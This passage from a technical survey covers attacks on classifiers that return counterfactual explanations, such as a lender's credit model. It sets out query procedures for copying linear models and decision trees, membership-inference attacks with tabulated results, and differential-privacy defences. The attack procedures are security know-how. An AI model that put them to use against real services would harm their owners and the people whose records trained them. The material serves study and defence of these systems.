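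The clamping attack produces a good copy, but the attacker can't be sure where the copy is wrong. Other researchers have looked for copies that agree with the target on every possible input. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), this work goes back to a 2016 finding that many commercial prediction services revealed enough information, such as confidence scores, for outsiders to extract linear models and decision trees efficiently. If a service returns only decisions and counterfactuals, an attacker can use the counterfactuals in place of those scores.

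For linear models, *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* extends the one-query result beyond straight-line distance. If the distance measure is smooth, the change from a record to its counterfactual determines the direction of the weights, so one counterfactual is enough for any number of features. The Manhattan distance has corners, so several different boundaries can have the same closest point.

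If the lender used the Manhattan distance and its features had no upper limit, the smallest change that gained acceptance would always be to raise $b$ alone, so the applicant at (0, 0) would receive (0, 1.25). This gives the competitor one point on the line and shows that $b$ counts for at least as much as $a$, but it doesn't give the slope. A second query from (0, 0.5) would add no information, because it returns the same counterfactual. A query from (1, 0) returns (1, 0.5), and the two points determine the line.

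In the general attack, the attacker uses one counterfactual to learn the direction in which the service moves people, then picks starting points whose counterfactuals are sure to differ. The attack needs at most $p + 1$ counterfactuals for $p$ features, unless the first query falls on the boundary. A lender with 20 features would be exposed after one query with straight-line distance and after at most 21 with Manhattan distance. Manhattan distance, which Wachter and colleagues preferred for its readable advice, is therefore somewhat safer, but 21 queries are still very few.

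A competitor may not be able to choose its queries, for instance if it has only decision letters from the lender's customers. The same paper shows how to calculate which other decisions follow from those letters. Suppose the lender refused someone at (0.5, 0.5) and accepted someone at (1, 1). A straight boundary can cross the line through those two points only once, so the lender must also refuse everyone on that line between (0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). With many letters, the competitor considers every boundary consistent with all of them. If a new applicant falls on the refusal side of all those boundaries, the competitor knows the lender would refuse them without having to ask. Ordinary optimisation software can do this quickly, and each counterfactual in the letters rules out more boundaries.

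These results assume that the service returns exactly the closest counterfactual, that the attacker knows the distance measure, and that features can take any value. The last assumption often fails for data about people. If a feature counts loans, the nearest valid counterfactual may overshoot the boundary to reach a whole number, which makes the equations slightly wrong. The results apply to logistic regression, which is common in lending, because its boundary is straight.

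### Exact copies of trees and forests

Decision trees have no slopes to recover, only thresholds. Sokol and Flach's explanations had already revealed some thresholds one customer at a time, and *From Counterfactuals to Trees* turned this into a procedure that finds all the ones that affect a decision. The attacker

1. picks a region, starting with the whole input space, and submits the point at its centre;
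2. asks for the closest counterfactual within that region;
3. reads off the features that changed, whose new values are thresholds of the tree;
4. cuts the region at those thresholds and repeats the procedure in each part.

If a region contains no counterfactual, every point in it gets the same decision as its centre, and the attacker doesn't need to search it further. In one example with two features, the attacker submits (0.5, 0.5) and receives (0.5, 0.4), which reveals a threshold at 0.4 on the second feature. A query in the region where the second feature is above 0.4 then reveals a threshold at 0.7 on the first feature. When no regions are left to examine, the copy is certain to agree with the target everywhere.

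In the worst case the thresholds cut the space into a complete grid, like a chessboard, and the attacker has to visit every cell. With $s_i$ thresholds on feature $i$, this takes up to

$$2\prod_i (s_i + 1) - 1$$

queries. That is 31 for two features with three thresholds each, but about two million for ten such features. The paper proves that no other attack that repeatedly divides the space can guarantee a better ratio to the number needed by someone who already knows the tree and only has to confirm it.

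Trees trained on real data are far from the worst case. In experiments on datasets including Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, the attack needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than PathFinding, a 2016 method that also recovers trees exactly but requires the service to reveal which branch each record ended in. The attack also made exact copies of random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, in tests on COMPAS. The number of queries grew more slowly than the size of the forest, because the trees overlap and a single smaller tree can often reproduce their joint decision. An attacker who runs out of queries still has a partial copy, and these partial copies had higher fidelity than those made by DualCF or the method of Aïvodji and colleagues with the same number of queries.

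A lender might return approximate counterfactuals to stop one attack, which would remove the guarantee but also make the lender's advice somewhat worse and other attacks more effective. The two attacks that train surrogates worked better with approximate counterfactuals from DiCE than with optimal ones, probably because the approximate ones were more varied.

The exact attack on trees also needs an unusually flexible service, one that can search any region the attacker names, return counterfactuals for accepted points as well as refused ones, and report reliably when a region contains no counterfactual. A lender that sends each refused applicant a single letter does none of this. An online tool that lets applicants limit what they can change, such as keeping their age fixed and their income below a set figure, comes much closer.

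## Whether a robust model is harder to copy

The models the competitor has copied so far had no defence against adversarial examples. If adversarial defences also protect against copying, copies should become less faithful as the defence gets stronger. The critic expects no such loss. The answer can be derived mathematically for linear models but requires experiments for neural networks, and the two most relevant experiments each address only half of the question.

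### Straight boundaries

Adversarial training looks for the alteration that does the most damage, and for a linear model this has a simple form. Give every good applicant the label $y = 1$ and every bad one $y = -1$. The model is right about an applicant when $y(w \cdot x + c)$ is positive. The worst alteration of size $\epsilon$ heads straight for the boundary and lowers this number by $\epsilon \lVert w \rVert$, so the trainer chooses $w$ and $c$ to minimise the average of

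$$\ell\big(y(w \cdot x + c) - \epsilon \lVert w \rVert\big),$$

where $\ell$ is a loss that grows as its argument falls. Whatever the budget, the result is another pair of $w$ and $c$, which is another straight boundary. One exact closest counterfactual reveals any straight boundary, so the defence has nothing to take away from the competitor.

The training can change the slope of the lender's line as well as its position. If the budget limits the largest change to any one feature, the amount subtracted becomes $\epsilon(|w_1| + |w_2|)$, which favours models that rely on fewer features. Suppose the lender's boundary moves from $3a + 4b = 5$ to $2a + 4b = 4$, so that $a$ counts for less. The applicant at (0, 0) now receives (0.4, 0.8). The line through that point at right angles to the applicant's path is $2a + 4b = 4$, the lender's new boundary, so the competitor has the defended model after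 one query.

Fidelity is therefore 100% before and after the defence, and a larger $\epsilon$ makes no difference. The exceptions, such as a counterfactual that stops at a feature's limit, also apply to an undefended linear model. The critic is right about this case, which matters in practice because logistic regression is common in lending.

### Smoother networks

A defence can change how much a network's boundary bends, and Dissanayake and Dutta tested whether this smoothness affects copying. They trained target networks with different amounts of L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights to the training loss. A heavier penalty keeps the weights small and so lowers the network's Lipschitz constant. They then attacked the targets through their counterfactuals, using the clamping attack. The smoother targets were easier to copy. They show this only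 in a graph, without a table of fidelities, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

They also proved a bound that points the same way. Let $f$ be the target's score, here the probability of acceptance, and $\hat f$ the surrogate's. Suppose the two agree at every counterfactual the attacker has collected, and that no point of interest near the boundary is more than $\rho$ from one of these counterfactuals. Then at each such point

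$$|\hat f(x) - f(x)| \le (L_f + L_{\hat f})\, \rho,$$

where $L_f$ and $L_{\hat f}$ are the Lipschitz constants of the two models. The proof takes one step. Start at the nearest counterfactual, where the scores are equal, and walk to $x$. On the way, each score can change by at most its own constant times the distance walked, and in the worst case they change in opposite directions.

With a spacing of 0.1, the scores can differ by at most 0.4 when both constants are 2, and by at most 0.1 when both are 0.5. The smoother model therefore seems four times easier to copy.

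But a competitor wants to match the lender's decisions, and a small difference in score can still mean a large difference in where the boundary runs. Suppose that at a point on the target's boundary, where the target's score is 0.5, the surrogate's score is off by the full amount the bound allows. If the surrogate's Lipschitz constant is 2, its score is off by 0.4 and its boundary is at least 0.2 away from the point. If the constant is 0.5, the score is off by only 0.1, but the boundary is still at least 0.2 away. The smoother surrogate therefore has no advantage in matching the boundary, which can be 0.2 out of place in both cases, and farther if the surrogate is flatter there than its constant permits.

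The lender's own model shows the problem from another side. Suppose it turns an applicant's total into a probability,

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t(3a + 4b - 5)}},$$

where $t$ sets how steeply the probability rises. The Lipschitz constant of $p$ is $5t/4$, so it is 2 when $t = 1.6$ and 0.5 when $t = 0.4$. The boundary is $3a + 4b = 5$ either way, and no applicant's decision changes. This lender could make its model four times smoother without making it any easier or harder to copy from exact counterfactuals.

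The experiment is therefore stronger evidence than the bound, because it measured fidelity, which is how often the copy's decisions match the original's. But the bound doesn't explain the experiment's result. Penalising the weights of a network with several layers probably limits how sharply its decision boundary can bend, as well as flattening its scores, and a boundary with fewer bends takes fewer counterfactuals to map. Another possible explanation is that very heavy regularisation flattened the network until it gave almost everyone the same decision, which would make it easy to copy.

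L2 regularisation isn't an adversarial defence. A small Lipschitz constant protects decisions only if the margins stay wide, and penalising the weights tends to shrink the margins along with the constant. The result applies most directly to defences that cap the Lipschitz constant by design, and less to adversarial training, which may need a more complicated boundary to fit the altered inputs.

### Copying adversarially trained classifiers

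Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022) copied adversarially trained models in *Careful What You Wish For*, which they believed was the first study to do so. The models were image classifiers, and the attacker received a probability for each class but no counterfactuals.

The attack, KnockoffNets, needs no knowledge of the target's design or training data. In the main comparison, the target recognised digits in photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. The attacker sent it up to 50,000 shrunken pictures from ImageNet, which mostly show animals and objects, and recorded the probability it assigned to each of the ten digits. The attacker then trained a network of a different design to reproduce those probabilities. Khaled and colleagues measured fidelity on photographs of house numbers that neither network had seen.

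To make the robust targets, they added altered versions of the training images to the training set and trained again. They altered the images with either projected gradient descent (PGD) or the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step. The strength of an alteration is the most it can change any pixel. The table gives the fidelity of the copies, in per cent, for the ordinary target and the four PGD targets.

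| Target | 15,000 queries | 25,000 queries | 50,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.5 | 72.0 | 84.8 |
| PGD, strength 0.03 | 59.7 | 72.6 | 85.2 |
| PGD, strength 0.05 | 63.4 | 75.6 | 87.4 |
| PGD, strength 0.10 | 65.8 | 76.8 | 86.3 |
| PGD, strength 0.15 | 63.3 | 75.3 | 85.5 |

Every robust target in the table was easier to copy than the ordinary one. The gap is widest with few queries, at up to 8.3 points, and narrows to between 0.3 and 2.5 points by 50,000 queries. Judging by the ordinary target's figures, an attacker would need about 21,000 queries to copy it as faithfully as 15,000 queries copied the target trained at strength 0.10. The FGSM targets behaved similarly, except that at 50,000 queries the one trained at strength 0.15 gave 84.6%, just below the ordinary target. Khaled and colleagues found the same general pattern on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits,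 where copies of robust targets had up to about 1.2 times the fidelity of copies of ordinary ones.

These results contradict the prediction that a defended model yields a worse copy. The prediction about strength has slightly more support. Fidelity rose as the strength went from 0.03 to 0.10 with 15,000 or 25,000 queries, but it fell between 0.10 and 0.15 for both kinds of target at all three query budgets. Perhaps a much stronger defence would make a model harder to copy than an ordinary one. However, the differences are small and reported without any measure of variation between runs, so they are weak evidence. The published figures also seem to contain an error, because the PGD and FGSM targets of strength 0.03 have identical results, to two decimal places, at both 15,000 and 25,000 queries.

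A bigger doubt is how strong the defence was. Khaled and colleagues generated the altered images before training on them, whereas the method of Mądry and colleagues keeps searching for new worst cases as the network changes, so the network can't just learn to resist one fixed set. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, yet all eight robust SVHN targets were slightly more accurate than the ordinary one (96.3–96.5% against 96.1%), which suggests the defence was mild. The robust targets had also trained on more images, which might by itself make a network easier to copy. The study didn't test this by including a target trained on images with random noise added.

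It also matters that the attacker used probabilities. Adversarial training changes how a network spreads its probability across classes, and the surrogate learned from those probabilities. A competitor who gets only a decision and a counterfactual from the lender does not see them, so the gain might shrink or disappear. However, Waheed and colleagues found in 2025 that the effect of adversarial training on copying varied between datasets.

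In the 2022 study, copies of robust targets also resisted adversarial examples about as well as the targets did, and better than copies of the ordinary target. The surrogate probably learned some of the target's robustness along with its probabilities. If so, a competitor who copies a defended model may get the defence without having to train it. Khaled and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that examples crafted to fool a target work less well on a copy that learned from different images. But that would also hold for a copy of the ordinary target, so it can't explain why the copies of robust targets did better.

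### The missing combination

Khaled and colleagues attacked robust models without using counterfactuals, and Dissanayake and Dutta used counterfactuals to attack models that had not been trained to be robust. The evidence on a lender that adversarially trains its classifier and also gives out counterfactuals is therefore indirect. Both experiments suggest that such a lender's model would be easier to copy, but the two effects would not necessarily add together, and the outcome could depend on which attack the competitor chooses.

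An attack that treats counterfactuals as ordinary records might do worse against a robust network, because the attack places the copied boundary about halfway between each applicant and their counterfactual. If adversarial training moved the network's boundary from a distance of 1 to 1.2 from the applicant at (0, 0), the copied boundary would be off by 0.6 instead of 0.5. Someone who ran only this attack could conclude that the defence works.

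The clamping attack stops adjusting the surrogate for a counterfactual once the surrogate accepts it, so a longer distance shouldn't cause the same errors. If fidelity fell under the first attack but held steady under the clamping attack, the defence would work only against a careless competitor. This is the familiar problem of adaptive attacks, which defeated defensive distillation.

### Robust counterfactuals

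In this literature, "robust" can describe either a model or a counterfactual. A model is robust if its decisions stay the same when the input changes slightly, while a robust counterfactual still gets the same decision when the *model* changes slightly, for instance after the lender retrains it on new data. To be robust, a counterfactual usually has to lie deeper inside the accepted region. A lender can have either kind of robustness without the other. Dissanayake and Dutta's slides list robust counterfactuals, along with noisy ones, as a potential defence against copying.

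One method for finding them, ROAR, borrows the form of adversarial training. It searches for the $x'$ that minimises

$$\max_{\Delta} \; \ell\big(f_{\theta + \Delta}(x')\big) + \lambda\, d(x, x'),$$

where $\Delta$ is a change to the model's parameters within a set limit and $\ell$ is small when the changed model accepts $x'$. The imagined adversary here alters the model, whereas in adversarial training it alters the input. If the lender thinks its threshold might rise from 5 to 5.5, the closest point that would survive the change is (0.66, 0.88). The applicant at (0, 0) has to move 1.1 instead of 1.

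A competitor who took that point for the boundary would draw the line $3a + 4b = 5.5$, which has the right slope but too high a threshold. If applicants are spread evenly over the square, this copy agrees with the lender about 93% of the time. But the other 7% are all people the lender would accept and the copy would reject, and they make up 44% of everyone the lender accepts.

Robust counterfactuals therefore hide some information about the model, but those produced by ROAR hid little in the experiments. When the service used ROAR on the FICO credit data, the clamping attack reached a fidelity of 92% with 100 queries and 95% with 200. With 200 queries it had reached 96% on counterfactuals that changed few features, so ROAR caused the competitor's copy to disagree with the model in about 5 cases in 100 instead of 4. The clamping penalty was designed for counterfactuals that lie inside the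 accepted region, which may be why placing them deeper in that region gave so little protection. C-CHVAE, which Dissanayake and Dutta also used to produce robust counterfactuals, protected the model much better, but its restriction to realistic records may account for some of that protection.

Smoothness could help the lender, and this may be the best argument for using an adversarial defence against copying. Requiring more confidence from each counterfactual barely protected the ordinary networks in *DualCF*, but in a smooth model a confident point can't lie close to the boundary. If the lender returns only points with a probability of at least 0.6, its counterfactuals lie at least 0.05 beyond the boundary when the Lipschitz constant is 2, and at least 0.20 beyond it when the constant is 0.5. Making this minimum distance four times as large hides the boundary better, but it also means refused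 applicants must go that much farther past it.

A competitor who can keep sending queries can overcome these difficulties with a few more of them. The lender refused (0, 0) and would accept (0.66, 0.88), so its boundary crosses the path between them. The competitor submits the midpoint, sees which half contains the crossing, and halves again. Ten such queries locate the crossing to within about 0.001, without further counterfactuals. If the boundary is straight, the path's direction gives the boundary's slope, and the copy is again almost exact. If the boundary is curved, the competitor can find one accurate boundary point per counterfactual, using about eleven queries for each.

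The extra depth gives more protection against a competitor who can't choose its queries, such as one working from customers' decision letters. This competitor can't test the midpoint, so it has to guess how far beyond the boundary the lender's advice goes. *RECAST*, a newer method for copying a model from counterfactuals, is designed for roughly this kind of attacker, who has little data and no live access to the service.

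## Inferring training data from counterfactual explanations

Counterfactuals can also reveal whose records were used to train the model. An attacker who holds someone's record may need only one query, because the distance from the record to its counterfactual is a clue to whether the record was in the training data.

### The distance attack

*On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* (Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel, 2022) introduced the first attacks that infer training data from counterfactual explanations. Training tends to push the decision boundary away from the records it uses, because the model learns to classify them confidently. Those records should therefore be farther from their counterfactuals than records the model was not trained on.

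The attacker doesn't need the model's scores or the record's correct label, which earlier attacks based on the model's loss required. In the simpler version, the attacker picks a threshold $\tau$ and calls the record a member if $d(x, x') \ge \tau$. This rule can mislead because records also lie at different distances from the boundary for reasons unrelated to training. The lender's applicant at (0, 0) is 1 away from the boundary, and an applicant at (0.5, 0.5) is 0.3 away. A threshold of 0.8 labels the first a member and the second a non-member, even if neither record influenced the model.

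The other version asks whether the distance is long for this particular record. Ideally the attacker would compute

$$\Lambda = \frac{\Pr[d(x, x') \mid x \text{ in the training data}]}{\Pr[d(x, x') \mid x \text{ not in the training data}]}.$$

The top half needs models trained with the record, which means a new set of models for every person. Pawelczyk and colleagues therefore estimate only the bottom half. The attacker

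1. draws several datasets from the same population and trains a "shadow" model on each, in imitation of the lender;
2. finds the record's counterfactual under each shadow model and measures the distance;
3. computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the logarithms of these distances;
4. chooses a false-positive rate $\alpha$ and calls the record a member if the lender's own counterfactual is farther away than $e^{\mu + \sigma \Phi^{-1}(1 - \alpha)}$.

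Suppose the shadow distances for the applicant at (0, 0) centre on 1, so $\mu$ is 0, and $\sigma$ is 0.15. The limit is about 1.42 with $\alpha$ at 1% and about 1.21 with $\alpha$ at 10%. If the lender's counterfactual is 1.3 away, the attacker calls the record a member only with $\alpha$ at 10%. The attacker can reuse the shadow models for every other record.

### How well the attack works

The tests used three datasets and three counterfactual generators: SCFE, which is gradient-based; C-CHVAE, which produces realistic records; and Growing Spheres, which samples points in ever larger shells around the record until one gets a different decision. Each target was a neural network trained on 5,000 records. For the likelihood-ratio version of the attack, each cell in the table shows the AUC, then the share of members found when the attacker wrongly flags 1% of non-members. The second measure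 matters because exposing even a few people with confidence does harm. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5 and find 1% of members.

| Dataset | SCFE | Growing Spheres | C-CHVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.499, 1.58% | 0.510, 0.95% | 0.507, 1.34% |
| HELOC (the FICO credit data) | 0.583, 1.35% | 0.503, 3.72% | 0.679, 5.13% |
| Diabetes (hospital readmissions) | 0.505, 1.13% | 0.505, 1.59% | no counterfactuals found |

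Most of these results are close to chance. Pawelczyk and colleagues obtained the best one, on HELOC with C-CHVAE, by reversing the rule and treating a *short* distance as the sign of membership, so it isn't evidence that training pushes the boundary away. They suggest that C-CHVAE's autoencoder, like other generative networks, tends to produce records close to those it was trained on. If so, the leak comes from the explainer, not the classifier. An attacker would also need to know in advance which way to apply the rule.

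In tests on logistic regressions trained on 5,000 synthetic records with 100 to 7,000 features, the attack improved as features were added, and the likelihood-ratio version could beat attacks that had access to the model's loss and the correct label. With thousands of features, even a straight boundary can lie far from individual training records. The lender's line is trivial to copy, but it has only two features, so no single applicant among thousands can move it much, and its counterfactuals reveal almost nothing about who was in the training data.

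### Attacks from 2026

*XposedMIA* (Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses no shadow models. The attacker starts with about 30 members and 30 non-members whose status is known, perhaps from a leak or from having contributed data to the model. The attacker requests a counterfactual for each and uses the distances to set both the threshold and its direction. Testing each target then takes one query. The table shows the attack's accuracy on tabular data, in per cent, where guessing gives 50. NICE builds a counterfactual by starting from the nearest real record with a different decision and copying its values one at a time until the decision changes.

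| Dataset | Features | NICE | Growing Spheres | Wachter and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 | 600 | 84.8 | 95.0 | 92.1 |
| Texas-100 | 6,170 | 62.7 | 82.0 | 76.3 |
| Location | 446 | 74.0 | 80.2 | 79.5 |
| Adult | 14 | 50.6 | 49.2 | 49.1 |

The high figures come from badly overfitted models. As a baseline, Hamdache and colleagues guess that a record was in the training data whenever the model classifies it correctly. This rule's accuracy is 50% plus half the gap between the model's accuracy on training data and on new data. The baseline scored 69.2% on Purchase-100, so that model was about 38 points more accurate on its training data than on new data. On Texas-100 it scored 65.2%, which beats the attack with NICE. The Adult model had no such gap, and the attack failed on it. A lender's well-tested model with a dozen features is more like the Adult model than the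 Purchase-100 model.

Hamdache and colleagues also attacked image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, their attack was right 84.3% of the time with DiVE, which generates counterfactual images with an autoencoder, and 72.2% of the time with a method that blurs parts of the image. For DiVE, calibration led to the reversed rule, which fits the explanation that generative explainers stay close to their training data.

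A failed search for a counterfactual can also be evidence that a record was in the training data. On Purchase-100, Growing Spheres found a counterfactual for 98.9% of non-members but only 88.7% of members, probably because members were farther from the decision boundary and the search stopped before reaching it. Adversarial defences that make the search harder may therefore not protect members if the search fails more often for them than for non-members.

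In *Explanations Leak*, the attacker receives both the model's scores and its counterfactuals, and trains shadow models on them. On the brain-signal (EEG) data, the attack's accuracy rose from 58% with scores alone to 77% with counterfactuals added. Its precision barely changed, from 70% to 71%, so it identified more of the training records without being wrong more often about the records it flagged.

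Babaei and Wang's attack uses only a set of released counterfactuals and 500 reference records from the same population. It checks whether the counterfactuals are more concentrated around the target's record than the reference records are. Combining several attacks of this type gave an AUC of 0.60 to 0.69 on COMPAS, but only 0.49 to 0.53 on HELOC, Adult and a newer census dataset. Babaei and Wang argue that realistic counterfactuals leak more because they resemble the training data. Some of their results fit this explanation, but the highest AUC, 0.694, came from SCFE, which is not designed to produce realistic counterfactuals.

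Babaei and Wang also ran the likelihood-ratio distance attack for comparison. On HELOC its AUC was 0.47 to 0.48, slightly below chance, possibly because its labels were reversed. The original pseudocode wrongly labels a record a non-member when its distance is unusually long, and their description of the attack repeats the error. If their program does too, the corrected AUC should be 0.52 to 0.53, which is still weak.

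### What adversarial defences did to membership leakage

Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested three empirical and three certified defences. Their attacker saw the model's confidence but no counterfactuals. The basic attack infers that a record was in the training data if the model is very confident of its correct label. A stronger attack first alters the record adversarially and then checks how confident the model still is. For certified defences, the attacker can use the lowest confidence that the certificate allows.

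Song and colleagues measure leakage by the attacker's advantage, which is twice the amount by which the attacker's accuracy exceeds 50%. On Yale Face, a set of portraits, the attacker's accuracy was 55.9% against the ordinary model and 76.1% against a model with one of the certified defences. The advantage therefore rose from 11.7% to 52.1%, a factor of about 4.5. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the attacker's accuracy from 57.4% to 75.7%, and a larger training budget leaked more. Adversarial training also increased leakage on non-image data, raising the attacker's accuracy from 55.4% to 60.1% on smartphone sensor readings with 561 features.

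The explanation has two parts. First, adversarial training pushes the model to keep its decision unchanged throughout a small region around each training record, so each record influences more of the model than a single point would. When Song and colleagues removed ten training images at a time and retrained, the model's confidence on the removed images changed more if it was adversarially trained. Second, the resistance to attack carries over only partly to new records. The CIFAR-10 model classified 96% of its training images correctly under attack, but only 47% of test images.

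Each of the six defences raised leakage on at least one dataset, but not on all of them. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the three certified defences lowered the attacker's accuracy from 57.1% to between 50.4% and 52.7%. Those models misclassified 10% to 25% of their own training images, so they hadn't fitted the data closely enough to leak much about it. When Song and colleagues used one of the certified defences on a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images, which the network could fit, the defended model leaked more than the ordinary one.

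*Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning* (2020) gives much the same explanation and discusses whether some robust models might also be more private. The Fashion-MNIST models are examples, but they are more private because they are worse classifiers, with 74% to 86% accuracy on new images compared with 92% for the ordinary model. The studies that Duddu and colleagues surveyed in 2023 support the main finding that adversarial training raises the risk.

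Song and colleagues tested another defence, which adds noise inside the network using mathematics from differential privacy. It increased leakage too. The noise hides small changes to the input, but not whether a particular record was in the training data.

### Does adversarial training strengthen the distance signal?

If adversarial training pushes the boundary away from training records in particular, it should make the distance attack stronger. This is an inference, since Song and colleagues didn't attack through counterfactuals, but their figures allow a rough calculation. If the model classifies a training image correctly under every attack within the training budget, that image has no counterfactual within that budget. An attacker could therefore call an image a member if the model classifies it correctly and its nearest counterfactual lies beyond the budget. The last column averages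 this rule's success rates on members and non-members.

| Training budget | Training images correct under attack | Test images correct under attack | Accuracy of the distance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 99.99% | 82.20% | 58.9% |
| 4/255 | 99.89% | 70.03% | 64.9% |
| 8/255 | 96.08% | 46.61% | 74.7% |

At the largest budget, checking only whether the model classifies the unaltered image correctly would give 56.4%, so most of the signal comes from the distance. On the sensor readings, the same threshold rule gives 59.3% for the adversarially trained model and 51.9% for the ordinary one. This comparison is a little unfair to the attacker of the ordinary model, who might do better with a shorter threshold. The figures also depend on whether projected gradient descent found the nearby counterfactuals that exist.

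These figures are from 2019, and robust models have improved since. The best CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's 2026 survey correctly classifies 75.28% of test images under attack. Even if it classified every training image correctly, this rule could reach only about 62% accuracy. The leak comes from the gap between training records and new ones, so a defence that pushed the boundary equally far from both would lengthen all counterfactuals without revealing whose records were used in training. Song and colleagues narrowed the gap with an extra penalty during training, which cut the attacker's accuracy on Yale Face from 68.8% to 63.1%. They left open whether robustness and privacy must conflict.

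Another of their remedies, raising the softmax temperature, weakened attacks that use confidence scores but would not help against attacks that use counterfactuals. It doesn't change any of the classifier's decisions, so the decision boundary and the closest counterfactuals stay the same.

The evidence goes against the expectation that adversarial defences also work against membership inference, at least for models with many features. A model like the one for Adult had hardly any distance signal to strengthen.

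### What differential privacy achieves, and what it costs

Unlike adversarial defences, differential privacy addresses membership directly. Pawelczyk and colleagues show that if the whole process that produces counterfactuals is private with parameter $\varepsilon$ (and $\delta = 0$), no attacker's average success on members and non-members can exceed

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1 - e^{-\varepsilon}}{2}.$$

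This is 55% for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 70% for 0.5, 82% for 1 and 97.5% for 3. The last of these promises very little.

Huang, Swoopes and colleagues (2023), in *Accurate, Explainable, and Private Models*, trained private logistic regressions and attacked them with both versions of the distance attack. Success fell to about 50% in nearly all cases, far below the limit. But on HELOC the models' accuracy on new applicants fell from 85% to 56% with $\varepsilon = 1$ and 53% with $\varepsilon = 0.5$. This is only slightly better than random guessing, so advice on how to satisfy such a model is of little use. The training set had only 5,000 records, and the noise needed to hide any one of them also hides much of the pattern. A lender with millions of customers would lose less accuracy for the same guarantee.

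The experiments in *Explanations Leak* used neural networks and weaker guarantees. These are the results for the EEG data, in per cent.

| $\varepsilon$ | Model's accuracy | Attack's accuracy without counterfactuals | Attack's accuracy with counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 96 | 58 | 77 |
| 10 | 90 | 57 | 68 |
| 5 | 88 | 38 | 74 |
| 3 | 87 | 27 | 79 |
| 1 | 82 | 26 | 43 |

With $\varepsilon = 3$, an attacker with counterfactuals did as well as against the unprotected model. That doesn't contradict the guarantee, which rules out very little at that level. An accuracy of 26% isn't good protection either, because on a yes-or-no question the attacker could reverse every answer and be right 74% of the time. For $\varepsilon = 1$, reversing the answers would make the attack without counterfactuals more accurate than the attack with them. The table shows that counterfactuals changed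 what the attacker could do, but it is poor evidence of how much privacy remained.

On a second dataset, where the task is to tell which building someone is in from 529 Wi-Fi signals, private training cut the model's accuracy from 100% to 86% with $\varepsilon = 10$ and to 40% with $\varepsilon = 1$. Private training did most of its harm through wrong decisions and had less effect on people seeking advice. On the EEG data, the average distance to a counterfactual stayed between 5.8 and 6.2 whatever the value of $\varepsilon$.

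The same experiments combined differential privacy with active learning, which trains on a small batch of records and then repeatedly adds those the model classifies with the least confidence. A record that never enters the training set can't be exposed as a member of it. Without added noise, active learning on a tenth of the Wi-Fi records gave the same accuracy as training on all of them. On the EEG data, the model needed 77% of the records to reach 95%.

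Active learning does little to protect the people whose records it selects. In one version, the owner selected the records and then trained privately on them. On the EEG data with $\varepsilon = 10$, 56% of the selected records stayed hidden from an attacker without counterfactuals, but only 9% from an attacker who had them. The noise added during training also doesn't protect the selection itself, which depended on the records and happened before the noise was added. When the private model made the selection instead, accuracy on the EEG data was higher, at 82% to 91%, about the same as private training without selection.

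### When the guarantee covers the explanation

A private model's guarantee covers counterfactuals that the lender computes using only the model and the applicant's record, because that computation does not use the training data again. The guarantee holds no matter how many of these counterfactuals an attacker collects.

Many explainers use the training data. NICE copies values from real records, and it produced all the counterfactuals in *Explanations Leak*, where the owner had built the explainer on the model's own dataset. The private model's guarantee therefore didn't cover the explanations, which may be part of the reason they helped the attacker so much. Babaei and Wang counted how many training records each counterfactual matched exactly. NICE's counterfactuals matched an average of 3.0 records on COMPAS, 0.76 on Adult and almost none on HELOC. COMPAS has only eight features, so many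 people share the same values and a match there doesn't single anyone out. SCFE's counterfactuals didn't match any records on any dataset.

C-CHVAE has a similar problem if its autoencoder was trained on the same records without noise. Even the distance that Wachter and colleagues preferred uses a statistic of the training data, because it divides each feature by its typical spread. That statistic probably reveals very little about any one person, but a strict guarantee would require the spread to be estimated privately or from public data.

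Huang and colleagues also tried leaving the model alone and making only the counterfactual private. Their method adds noise to the applicant's predicted probability, cuts the result off at 0 and 1, converts it back to a score $f'(x)$, and returns the change

$$\frac{s - f'(x)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

The model kept its accuracy, and the simple threshold attack did no better than chance. Huang and colleagues argue that the noise in the first step makes everything after it private. This argument doesn't establish the privacy guarantee, because the last step uses the weights $w$, which the model learned from the training records without any noise, and the returned change is exactly parallel to $w$.

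The noise also makes the advice less useful. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the noise is as large as the whole range of probabilities. For an applicant with a predicted probability of 0.2, there is a 41% chance that the noisy value falls to 0 or below, which makes the recommended change infinitely large unless the software caps it. There is a 37% chance that the noisy value exceeds 0.5, which makes the recommended change point away from acceptance. Each answer with fresh noise also weakens the overall privacy guarantee. Even if each answer were private with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, ten answers about the same training data could add up to $\varepsilon = 5$, and the limit on the attacker's success would rise from 70% to 99.7%.

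Babaei and Wang suggest giving everyone in a class the same typical example instead of a personal counterfactual. An attacker can't use the distance to a fixed example to learn where the boundary runs near a particular applicant, and the owner would have to add noise only once, when choosing the example. But an applicant close to acceptance would get the same target as one far from it, and might be told to change much more than necessary.

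## Manipulated models, data and explanations

Manipulation distorts or exploits a model and its explanations, whereas copying the model or inferring its training data leaves both unchanged. Adversarial training assumes that the model's owner is honest and that the attacker controls only the input. Its value therefore depends on whether the manipulator is the owner, a contributor of training data, a customer or someone who alters another person's input.

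### An owner who rigs the model

Auditors can use counterfactuals to check a model for discrimination. For example, they compute how much refused women and refused men would have to change, on average, to be accepted, and pass the model if the two averages are nearly equal. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* describes how an owner could train a model that passes this test but lets one group gain acceptance with much smaller changes.

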